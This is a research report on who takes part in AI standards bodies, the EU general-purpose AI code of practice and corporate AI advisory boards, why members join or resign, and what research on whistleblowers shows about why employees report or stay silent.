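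The interviewees respected the established standards bodies for their reputation and procedures, but many doubted that these bodies were competent to settle questions such as what counts as fair treatment. The bodies' members had traditionally worked on things they could measure, and under their procedures, participants are expected to express disagreements in technical terms. An expert with an ethical objection may therefore have to present it as a question of accuracy or testing to get a hearing.

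One interviewee estimated that a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the standards process. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, so a newcomer could spend all of a short project learning how to contribute. Participants who knew the procedures could easily sideline those who did not.

Interviewees, like the ITU, said that smaller organisations and the Global South often lacked the time and money to take part. One contrasted well-paid industry representatives who spent 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggled to find five. The 80 hours may be an exaggeration, but even a normal 40-hour week would give the industry representative eight times as long to read drafts and talk to other members.

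According to the interviewees, OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the committees, although they were among the companies with the most to contribute. They had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it, because their products did not need common standards to function. They preferred newer bodies that produced similar documents faster. Even a wealthy company, then, will not send its experts unless it expects the committee to matter.

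Nobody outside JTC 21 could easily check who its members were. CEN and CENELEC did not publish a list, and their code of conduct told participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added some whom others had named as members, and used speaker biographies and similar pages to find a few more. It identified 143 people:

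| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had only one identifiable representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. Two people who had recently left Huawei were still on the committee while working for other organisations, which fits Isaak's observation that people can carry their committee work from job to job.

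The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations typically had more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". The European Commission replied that industry was still in the majority. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and said civil society clearly had more experts here than in work on other safety regulations.

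The count is a rough guide. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts took part, while Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, report more than 1,000. The group's sample would be about 70 percent of the smaller total but 14 percent of the larger, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of a participant. Consultants looking for clients also have a reason to mention the committee online, which could inflate their share, though the group saw no reason to expect bias in who does so.

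Published lists from national committees support the general picture more firmly. By the group's count, 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee came from industry. Industry also supplied more than half of the French and British committees, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These lists overstate how many people do the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

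### Delay and unpaid work

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI Act standards to be ready in 2025. A single dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some members, with strong support from large American companies, wanted to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Others objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

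Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of stalling to keep the work at international level. They offered no direct proof, and there was a real disagreement over substance. The Commission said that 42001 treats risk as a risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. Roberts and Ziosi also heard a more innocent explanation for slow progress in AI standards generally. Some participants could not attend regularly, and newcomers reopened questions the others had nearly settled.

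Organisers therefore face a trade-off, because wider participation brings in people who may notice what industry has missed but can also lengthen the work. Long projects are hardest on the people with the least support. A corporate standards specialist earns a salary during another year of meetings, while an unpaid expert who gives five hours a week gives up about 250 more hours of their own time. Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels, and one participant from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

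The volume of work was also growing. Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 JTC 21 projects, published or in development, in November 2025, including 31 meant to become harmonised standards. About 20 projects in the international committee SC 42 overlapped with JTC 21's work. Some experts belonged to both committees, and Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees said people who could not attend SC 42 missed discussions that affected the European drafts.

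In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards faster. They allowed a standard that passed its enquiry ballot to be published without a separate final vote, and they assigned the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, about a year later than the Commission had wanted.

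The change saves everyone time by removing one ballot, and a firm end date may persuade tired volunteers to stay. However, the experts most active in a committee tend to be those whose employers pay them to take part, so a small drafting group is likely to favour sponsored participants. Others may feel that years of attendance have earned them only the right to comment on a nearly finished text. They would then expect to have less influence, and those who came mainly to protect the public might be among the first to leave.

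### Does industry's majority amount to capture?

The number of industry members on these committees is weak evidence of what critics often call capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. It is even weaker evidence of bad motives. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, corporations and consultancies outnumber civil society by 78 to 13, or six to one. Suppose that each side had the same number of qualified experts and that all of them cared equally about the public. The committee would still have this ratio if employers paid for 12 percent of the industry experts to attend and for 2 percent of the others.

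The real funding gap could be smaller and still produce the same result, because the two sides start with unequal numbers of experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) notes that people with the right technical expertise usually work in industry already. It adds that membership fees, unpublished drafts and confusing procedures make it hard for outsiders to judge whether taking part is worth the effort. A public-spirited expert may stay away for that reason alone.

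Members' actions are better evidence of employers' influence than the number of members is. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that lobbying by technology companies often kept international standards at the level of recommendations, because requirements cost industry a lot of money. The same expert objected to the international definition of risk, which would have let companies weigh people's rights against their own profits and opportunities. If this account is right, employers' interests affected the texts.

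Even so, the people who wrote those texts may not have intended harm. ISO and IEC expect their committees to use the common definition of risk, so the drafters were following ordinary practice. According to the same expert, nobody on SC 42 challenged the definition until JTC 21 examined it in light of a law. That suggests that almost everyone on the committee had a similar job, and that nobody had both the time and a reason to object. More virtuous engineers might not have helped much if they also worked for AI companies.

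The absence of OpenAI and similar companies is inconclusive. If a committee seat gave a company control over its own rules, these companies should have wanted one. But they were active in newer bodies where they may have had even more influence.

On balance, industry's majority mostly reflects who has a budget and where the experts work. The drafting history gives some reason to think that this majority tilts the standards towards companies' interests, but much less reason to think that individual members are cynical. If anything, the surveys of German engineers suggest that they are not. A committee with unequal resources needs funding for other participants, whereas one full of dishonest members would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Disclosure would help in either case, particularly from consultants, who do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

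### What funding for independent experts has achieved

The EU has tried to correct the imbalance since 2012. Under its regulation on standardisation, it funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. They have a right to take part in European standards work but cannot vote. Natalia Giorgi, who represents workers for the European Trade Union Confederation, described collecting comments and attending meetings as a full-time job.

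This money has at least helped people take part. Civil-society members and independent experts were very active in JTC 21's working groups, which do the drafting, and told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. But people like to think that their work has made a difference, and nobody has compared the drafts with what the committee would have written without them. Dornier agreed that participation in AI standards was higher than usual but said that its impact would become clear only after the votes.

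The funding has gaps. The four organisations do not automatically have access to the ISO and IEC committees, and Dornier said that taking part there as well would require twice the resources. Academics and participants from the Global South mostly fall outside the scheme. Several of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed wanted small, continuing grants for these two groups. StandICT.eu, which funds experts through open calls, is one of the few existing sources. Continuity is important because new members take a long time to learn, and a one-year grant could run out before its holder had become effective.

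NIST's zero drafts and a similar pilot at the UK's AI Standards Hub are a less demanding way for outsiders to contribute comments. Some civil-society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that anything short of full participation would give them no meaningful influence. Commenting suits people who have one useful point to make and don't want to spend years on a committee, but it is no substitute for being present when the members negotiate the wording.

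Roberts and Ziosi also suggest crediting academics for standards work much as universities credit them for citations. An academic who spends two years on a standard may have nothing to show a promotion committee. Formal credit would cost little and, unlike a travel grant, would appeal to academics' concern for their reputation. It could attract some people who mainly want the credit, so a standards body would need to record who did the drafting as well as who attended.

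## Why do people join AI safety forums and advisory boards, and why do they resign?

Members of a forum or advisory board do not even have the power to draft text, as standards experts do, yet many people accept a seat. Some have publicly explained what they hoped to gain, usually when they joined or left.

### What a seat offers

Some people join to get information. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board until 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine former members wrote that serving on the board let them learn what police suppliers were considering making, as well as what they already sold. They could then warn the public and legislators. Early information is the kind of selective incentive Olson described, but these members said they wanted it largely for other people's benefit.

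Members also hope to change what companies do. When the digital-rights organisation Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, it said it wanted to help set evidence-based policies and create ways to hold companies to account for harm to human rights. One of its staff already sat on an EU expert group on AI, and Access Now expected the Partnership to extend that work.

Participants can also make useful contacts, though the host can make this difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz represented the European Writers' Council in talks on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which model developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, she described looking for allies without a full list of participants. She wrote down every name that appeared on her screen during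 meetings and looked the people up afterwards.

An invitation can give standing to a member's cause as well as to the member. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when Google asked her to join an advisory council in 2019. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) wrote that she welcomed the chance to offer a conservative view and test her thinking against other people's. She also found the invitation a reassuring sign that Google would treat a wide range of opinions fairly. Her organisation relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience, and worried that the company suppressed conservative voices. She therefore had both civic reasons and her employer's interest in mind, much as a sponsored participant might.

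A sense of duty is clearest in the account of Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who was also a member of that council. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) argued that large technology companies must act on what they know without waiting for the law. If so, someone who understands the technology has a reason to help a company write its internal rules, even if legislators should already have written them.

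People in different positions want different things from a seat on the same forum or board. The table below is partly inferred from what each kind of member stands to gain or lose.

| | Company delegate | Academic | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Early view of rules the employer may have to follow | Problems and plans that companies do not publish | Warning of products or rules to oppose |
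| Influence | Keeps compliance cheap; the employer can refuse to sign | Expert argument | Speaks for people who are absent; can go to the press |
| Contacts | Officials and other companies | Industry and other disciplines | Allies |
| Standing | Belongs mostly to the employer | Recognition, but colleagues may doubt the member's independence | A hearing for the cause, but supporters may see a sell-out |
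| Cost of time | The employer pays | Often unpaid | Falls on a small staff |

### Unequal seats in the EU code

The talks on the EU code brought all three kinds of member together. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it from September 2024, and some 1,000 participants could give feedback (Euronews, 2025). The Commission divided the work among four groups and planned three drafting rounds. It said participants could comment during each meeting or in writing within two weeks.

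Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the process was more restrictive. They had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, where others could vote for them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. During the meeting, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The Commission had approved nearly 400 organisations, so if 350 had each submitted one question, 340 questions would normally have gone unanswered.

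Companies that develop models could also attend separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list, fifteen in all, were American. Civil-society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said officials told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

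These accounts come from people whom two campaign groups chose to interview, so they may overrepresent the dissatisfied. But they agree on the details of the meetings, which other participants could easily have contradicted. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave the Commission more credit, saying the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

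The companies could also make a stronger threat than campaign groups could. Signing the code was voluntary, and one civil-society representative said it would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly. In Hirschman's terms, the possibility of exit strengthened the companies' voice. A campaign group that walked out would embarrass the Commission, but the code could still work without that group.

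The third draft, from March 2025, let companies choose whether to consider large-scale illegal discrimination, a risk they previously had to assess. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change in identical words. That suggests the companies influenced the draft but doesn't prove it, because the draft's defenders also argued that, under the Act, the mandatory list should cover only risks arising from a model's most advanced capabilities. The participants who signed 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) disputed this reading.

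Participants who disliked the draft EU AI Code of Practice responded in different ways. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the talks on 2 April, complaining of missing safeguards for the right to information and of the industry's overwhelming influence, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. "We have not been heard", said its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, as quoted in De La Feld (2025), *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*. A group of rights holders, including film producers and publishers, said that no code would be better than this draft, Fortune (2025) reported. The 16 organisations and individuals who signed the 5Rights Foundation's letter objected publicly but kept working on the text.

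The Commission published the final version of the code in July 2025. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. WITNESS, a human-rights group, called the code a significant step towards building fundamental rights into the governance of general-purpose AI models, but criticised the closed-door talks with industry. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, had complained in June that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The code seems to have kept enough for some campaigners to welcome it, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the people who stayed.

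In 2026, developers could still rely on the code because European standards for their models were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, those standards will be ready in August 2027 or later. Participants who want to change the code must now wait for the Commission to update it.

### Three other forums

Forums where companies and governments discuss AI safety differ greatly in whom they admit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body. Its delegates are sponsored participants, and it includes no outside critics whose approval the companies could advertise. Serving as a delegate is more like an ordinary work assignment than a seat on an ethics board. A delegate who loses faith in the forum can ask for other work, and outsiders may never find out.

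NIST's consortium admits a wider range of organisations. In 2025 the US government renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the consortium belonged to, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium was still advising NIST in 2026, so a company that joined for contact with officials still has it, but a researcher who joined because of the word "safety" may wonder whether the center still wants the same advice.

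The Partnership on AI includes both companies and their critics. Technology companies founded it in 2016, and by 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, according to VentureBeat. Its own *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* lists the Partnership among the contributors to the EU code. The mixed membership gives campaigners access to companies they want to change, but it also means the Partnership has to look for positions both sides can accept.

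### Access Now leaves the Partnership

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, about a year after joining. The Partnership had offered an open platform for discussion and for developing good practice, and it provided at least the discussion. Access Now said in its resignation letter that it had learned from other members and valued the chance to contribute.

But Access Now had also hoped to affect how companies behave. It wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also could not use what the Partnership produced, because it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, while the Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition without taking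 a position. Two of the Partnership's members, Amazon and Microsoft, sold facial recognition technology.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said its work had already influenced some companies, and her examples included Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a competition to detect deepfakes. She declined to name companies that had taken part in its work on fairness and transparency. A year is a short trial, but entering a competition is weak evidence that a company has changed its products, and outsiders could not check the cases she did not name.

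The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were members of the Partnership when Access Now left. All three had led or supported bans on facial recognition, so disagreeing with the Partnership's companies on this issue was not enough to make a group resign. They may have expected less from the Partnership, or spent less time on it. They could also pursue bans elsewhere, as Access Now intended to do when it said it would put its efforts where they would have the most impact.

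### Google's council ends before its first meeting

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the company's council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight members included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and James. They were to meet four times that year, advise on problems such as facial recognition, and speak for themselves rather than their institutions. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

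According to Bryson, Google wanted the members to "stress test" its draft policy on facial recognition and had set aside the whole first meeting for it. That meeting would take one day of a total commitment of about four days at most. Google told her it wanted people who knew things its staff did not, and who would criticise it bluntly but listen to one another. Google did not offer the council power over its decisions.

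The members never found out whether Google would take their advice. Employees started a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and James later said it had more than 2,500 signatures. According to Business Insider, they argued that appointing her "elevates and endorses her views". James called the campaign name-calling and character assassination. The drone executive's presence also revived an argument among Google's staff about military uses of AI.

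Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, resigned within days, saying he did not believe the council was "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". Other members faced many demands to justify staying, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. The philosopher Luciano Floridi publicly debated whether to resign and decided to stay, as did Bryson. James did not resign either. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

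A member's reputation thus depended partly on who the other members were, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, although here the damage came from one controversial appointment rather than a payment. Bryson admitted that she had not looked closely at the list of members when Google sent it. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, the investor Ellen Pao advised people to examine a group before committing to it, and said that just asking about its membership can often change who is on it.

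Bryson thought everyone would be less safe without the council, including the disadvantaged people its critics wanted to protect. She may be right that Google lost useful criticism, but the council had no track record from which to judge how much.

### Axon's board resigns

Axon's board lasted long enough for its members to judge it by results. They knew Axon could reject their advice, and it sometimes did, but in return they expected Axon to consult them. The chair, Barry Friedman, later said the board's operating principles required Axon to consult it before announcing a plan like the one that caused the split.

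For several years the members thought the arrangement worked. In their statement, they credit the board with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They also say Axon came to support legislation on licence-plate readers. These are the members' own claims, but The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) also reports that the board's work led Axon to ban facial recognition on its body cameras.

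In May 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. The trial would have covered only situations in which a drone might save a police officer from having to use a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also proposed controls for the trial. They had just started writing a public report.

On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, with cameras watching continuously for an attack. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Friedman said he "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board. Smith believed the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety,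 according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. At most eight of them had voted against the trial, so at least one of the four who had supported it must have left too. Opposition to armed drones in general therefore cannot explain all the resignations. A member who had supported the trial may have objected to the broken promise of consultation, to the greater surveillance in the new plan, or to both. The nine did not say why the other three stayed.

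Axon paused the project the same day. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said the discussion had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues. Three months later Axon introduced a new advisory council under one of its own executives. The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from this council on the company's website. By 2023 Axon was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity. It had also bought a company that made drones for the military, although it said it had not shipped any drone with a Taser.

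### Does membership lend credibility without changing the company?

Critics of advisory boards argue, roughly, that a board improves a company's reputation and makes legislators feel less need to act, even if the company ignores every recommendation. In their view, outsiders can't see whether a company listens to its advisers, but they can see that respected people agreed to advise it, so they conclude that the company takes the problem seriously.

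Several experts in MIT Technology Review's collection made parts of this argument about Google. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute said that unless companies disclose how they choose members and what a board may do, the public cannot tell whether the board is a moral compass or a rubber stamp. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, thought such boards offered insight at best and "cover" at worst. Accountable Tech (2020) and other groups made the argument directly to five members of Facebook's Oversight Board, which was not yet operating, in a July 2020 letter urging them to demand real authority or publicly step down.

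Bryson replied that Google wanted advice from people it would never employ, and had not asked the council's members to certify that it was ethical. This is a fair description of what the members accepted, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because the public may take a famous member's name as approval whatever the terms of the role.

Axon's early record is a better answer. If the board did keep facial recognition off body cameras, the company got its credibility partly by changing a product. The board's vote of 8 to 4 did not stop Axon from announcing a larger plan, but Axon paused within hours after nine members resigned publicly. The advisers had leverage because Axon benefited from their credibility and they could withdraw it by resigning. But they could do that only once, and afterwards they could no longer see what the company was planning.

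Members can withhold their approval without resigning. The signatories of the 5Rights Foundation's letter criticised the EU code while helping to write it. One anonymous civil-society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory: "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it". But the same person feared that the minimum requirements would fall if groups like theirs left. That risk is probably the strongest case for staying, and the case depends on members' freedom to disagree in public. The Partnership on AI made disagreement harder to see because it named its members but rarely said which of them had contributed to a policy paper, so readers could not tell whether a particular group had supported or opposed it.

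A board's effect on legislation is the hardest part to settle. If binding rules would prevent 100 harmful incidents, and a board's good reputation makes legislators 10 percentage points less likely to pass them, the board leads to 10 more incidents on average. Its advice must then prevent more than 10 incidents for the board to do good overall. Nobody has measured either number. Some boards may make laws more likely, as members of Axon's board thought theirs had done for licence-plate readers. One of them, the law professor Ryan Calo, still concluded that ethics needs law as a "backstop".

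### Do members leave because of workload or lost hope?

None of the people and groups who resigned publicly in these cases gave workload as the main reason. Acquisti left a role that would have taken about four days in a year. Axon's board members had served for years and resigned within days of a broken promise. Access Now and Reporters Without Borders both said taking part had not achieved enough.

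The timing of Reporters Without Borders' departure also fits its explanation that it no longer wanted to support the EU code. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, nearly a month late and without warning, and participants had to send their final comments by the end of the month. Many civil-society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Reporters Without Borders left on 2 April, after this deadline, when most of the work was over, so leaving saved it little time.

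Public resignations are a poor sample of departures, however. A group that feels cheated has a reason to write an open letter, while an exhausted volunteer can just stop attending. If nine members drift away from overwork for each one who resigns in protest, newspapers will report only the protest. People may also prefer to say that a forum failed them than that they could not keep up. These cases show that people can leave because they no longer expect their participation to make a difference, but not how often this happens.

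The two causes also work together. Access Now considered both time and results when it decided to put its effort where it would matter most. People may accept five hours of work a week if they think a draft is improving, but not if they think the host has already decided. A forum could learn more by recording attendance and comments in each drafting round and asking people who stop why they did. Even with such records, it would be hard to separate the two causes for the EU code's third draft, because participants received bad news about their influence and a short deadline at the same time.

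What a host should offer depends on why people join and why they resign. Money for staff would help a small organisation that cannot read every draft, but it would not have kept Axon's nine members, who wanted the company to consult them as it had promised. Vox's proposal for a successor to Google's council seems more useful for members in their position. Under that proposal, the board would publish specific recommendations, and the company would have to say whether it had followed them and why.

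## What moves people to report wrongdoing, and what keeps them silent?

An employee who reports their company may lose a career, which is a greater loss than the part-time role an adviser gives up by resigning from its board. Whistleblowing in AI companies is recent, so most of the evidence on why people take the risk of reporting comes from government agencies and older industries such as drug manufacturing.

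### The steps between seeing and reporting

People rarely decide to report in a single moment. They have to notice a problem, judge it serious, feel responsible for acting, expect the recipient to do something, accept the likely consequences for themselves and choose a channel. Someone can stop at any step, and a person whose first report fails has to go through several of them again.

Most employees have nothing to report in a given year. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a 2010 survey of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which guards fair employment practices in the government. The board invited 71,970 employees and received 42,020 replies. About 10 percent of respondents said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their own agency during the previous year.

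Starting a new job often helps people notice wrongdoing. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is based on interviews with 26 people who had helped the US government recover money from drug companies. Of the 22 who worked for the accused company, 16 came across the fraud after joining it or moving up to a new position. Established colleagues may have known about the same practices but come to see them as normal.

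People also disagree about what is serious. One of these whistleblowers said colleagues thought the violation was no worse than driving at 60 in a 55-mile-an-hour zone. Another feared that the drug would kill someone, and doubted they would have been as brave about a cream for nappy rash. In the federal survey, employees who worried more that their proof was weak, or that the misconduct was not serious enough, were less likely to have reported it. Only 4 percent of the problems they had seen were dangers to public health or safety, while 60 percent were waste, so the survey is a better guide to how people report waste than danger.

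Even a serious problem may seem like someone else's job, especially when several people know about it. Some of the pharmaceutical whistleblowers felt responsible because their training let them see a danger that colleagues had missed. One described reporting as "an act of responsibility" rather than heroism.

Doubt that a report will lead to action can also keep people silent. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 12 of 30 well-known whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Such doubts are often justified. Among the 22 drug company insiders, 12 said managers had dismissed their complaints and told them to follow orders.

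People who report wrongdoing can suffer severely for it. Eighteen of the 22 insiders described pressure from the company, at least eight said the financial consequences were devastating, and only two still worked in the industry after the case ended. Some thought most of their colleagues had kept quiet because, for family or personal reasons, they could not risk their jobs.

Most people who report wrongdoing do so internally. Of the 1,764 federal employees who reported misconduct, 1,405 told only supervisors, senior officials or their agency's own inspector general, 272 used both internal and external channels, and 87 (5 percent) went only to outsiders. Employees were more likely to keep a report internal if they thought their organisation was fair or if it had taught them about their rights. Concern for others did not predict which channel they chose, which counts against some scholars'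 view that people who report externally have worse motives than those who report internally.

### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argue that potential whistleblowers have to trade off fairness, which requires treating everyone by the same standard, against loyalty, which requires favouring their own group. If they are right, an employee who stays silent may be acting on a moral value.

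Waytz and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with online workers. They began by measuring how strongly 83 people preferred fairness to loyalty. They then asked how likely these people would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. People who preferred fairness were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, so the preference accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in willingness. Only the measure that made people choose between fairness and loyalty predicted willingness; separate ratings of the two did not.

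Researchers then tried to change this preference in two experiments. Some participants wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, and others argued the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to report was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. In the second experiment, which repeated the first with new participants, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30. The essays made the most difference when the offender was a relative or friend, and no clear difference when the offender was a stranger.

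Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported rated the influence of fairness on their decision at 7.98 out of 10 and loyalty at 4.72. Those who had not reported rated loyalty at 7.55 and fairness at 4.51. Both groups may have been justifying themselves, for example by citing loyalty rather than admitting they were afraid.

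The last experiment came closest to observing behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote about fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw a shoddy piece of work supposedly submitted by a previous participant. The fairness group was more willing to say that this person had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies, averaging 4.36 out of 7 compared with 3.72 for the loyalty group. But participants lost nothing by reporting, and the accused was an anonymous stranger who could not retaliate. None of the experiments included a neutral essay, so it is unclear whether thinking about fairness encouraged reports or thinking about loyalty discouraged them.

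An employee may also report a problem out of loyalty, to save the company from a worse scandal. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) challenge the original account, arguing that whistleblowers also choose between loyalties to narrower and wider groups. They expect people to find reporting easier when something at work draws attention to the wider group.

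### What federal employees did

Dungan and colleagues used the federal survey to look for the same trade-off among people who had faced a real decision. They compared the 1,764 employees who had reported misconduct with 1,312 who had seen it and not reported it. They used the survey questions to build 14 measures, including job satisfaction, fear of reprisal, loyalty and concern for others.

Concern for others had the strongest association with reporting. Of the employees in the comparison, 57 percent had reported. One more point of concern for others, on a five-point scale, would multiply the odds of reporting by 1.32, raising that figure to about 64 percent. One more point of loyalty, on a four-point scale, would lower it to about 54 percent, but the link with loyalty was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance after the researchers accounted for how frequent and costly the misconduct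 was.

These measures separate morality from self-interest less neatly than their names suggest. The loyalty questions covered damage to the organisation's reputation, but also spoiling relationships with co-workers and being seen as disloyal, which an employee might fear for selfish reasons. Such fears are realistic, according to Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), who review experiments in which people who had behaved questionably disparaged those who spoke out. One question on concern for others asked whether respondents would defend other people's rights even if it brought them ridicule. This nearly describes whistleblowing, so the questionnaire itself may have produced part of the association. Employees also answered after they had reported or kept quiet, and may have described their values to fit what they had done.

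Dungan and colleagues tried to avoid this last problem in a smaller study by asking 150 employed people about their values and workplace before mentioning whistleblowing. Of the 14 measures, only loyalty and concern for others predicted willingness to report. Participants expected protection from reprisal and fear of it to matter much more, and ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh. Participants may underestimate how much moral concerns influence people, but the study measured only intentions.

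### Intending to report and reporting

People who intend to report wrongdoing may not do so. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of earlier studies, using 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. A profile of employees who say they would report is therefore less useful for predicting who will.

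People also overestimate how often they would act. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange in which only 9.4 percent of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance. The federal figure of 57 percent is much higher, but it includes anyone who mentioned the problem to an immediate supervisor.

Part of the difference in the meta-analysis may come from how researchers collect data. Someone who has just expressed strong values in a questionnaire may want to appear consistent when asked about reporting a moment later. A real report also depends on circumstances the questionnaire misses, such as whether the witness kept a crucial email. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, adds that the meta-analysis compared studies with different designs and, for several factors, lacked data on either intentions or behaviour.

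Oelrich studied both real and imagined decisions about reporting in one survey of 1,416 employees at companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime at work, and they described what they had done and feared. The others answered questions about an imagined case. Age, sex, seniority and length of service had no clear effect on actual reporting. Fear of retaliation and the company's compliance measures, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct or training, were related to both real and imagined decisions.

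These relationships were stronger in real cases than in imagined ones. For real cases, Oelrich scored reporting as 5 and silence as 1. Each additional point of fear, on a five-point scale, lowered the score by 0.32 in real cases, equivalent to an 8-percentage-point lower chance of reporting, but by only 0.08 in imagined ones. Each additional compliance measure raised the score by 0.59 in real cases, or about 15 percentage points, and by 0.30 in imagined ones. People considering a hypothetical crime thus seem to underestimate how much fear would deter them from reporting and how much compliance measures would help.

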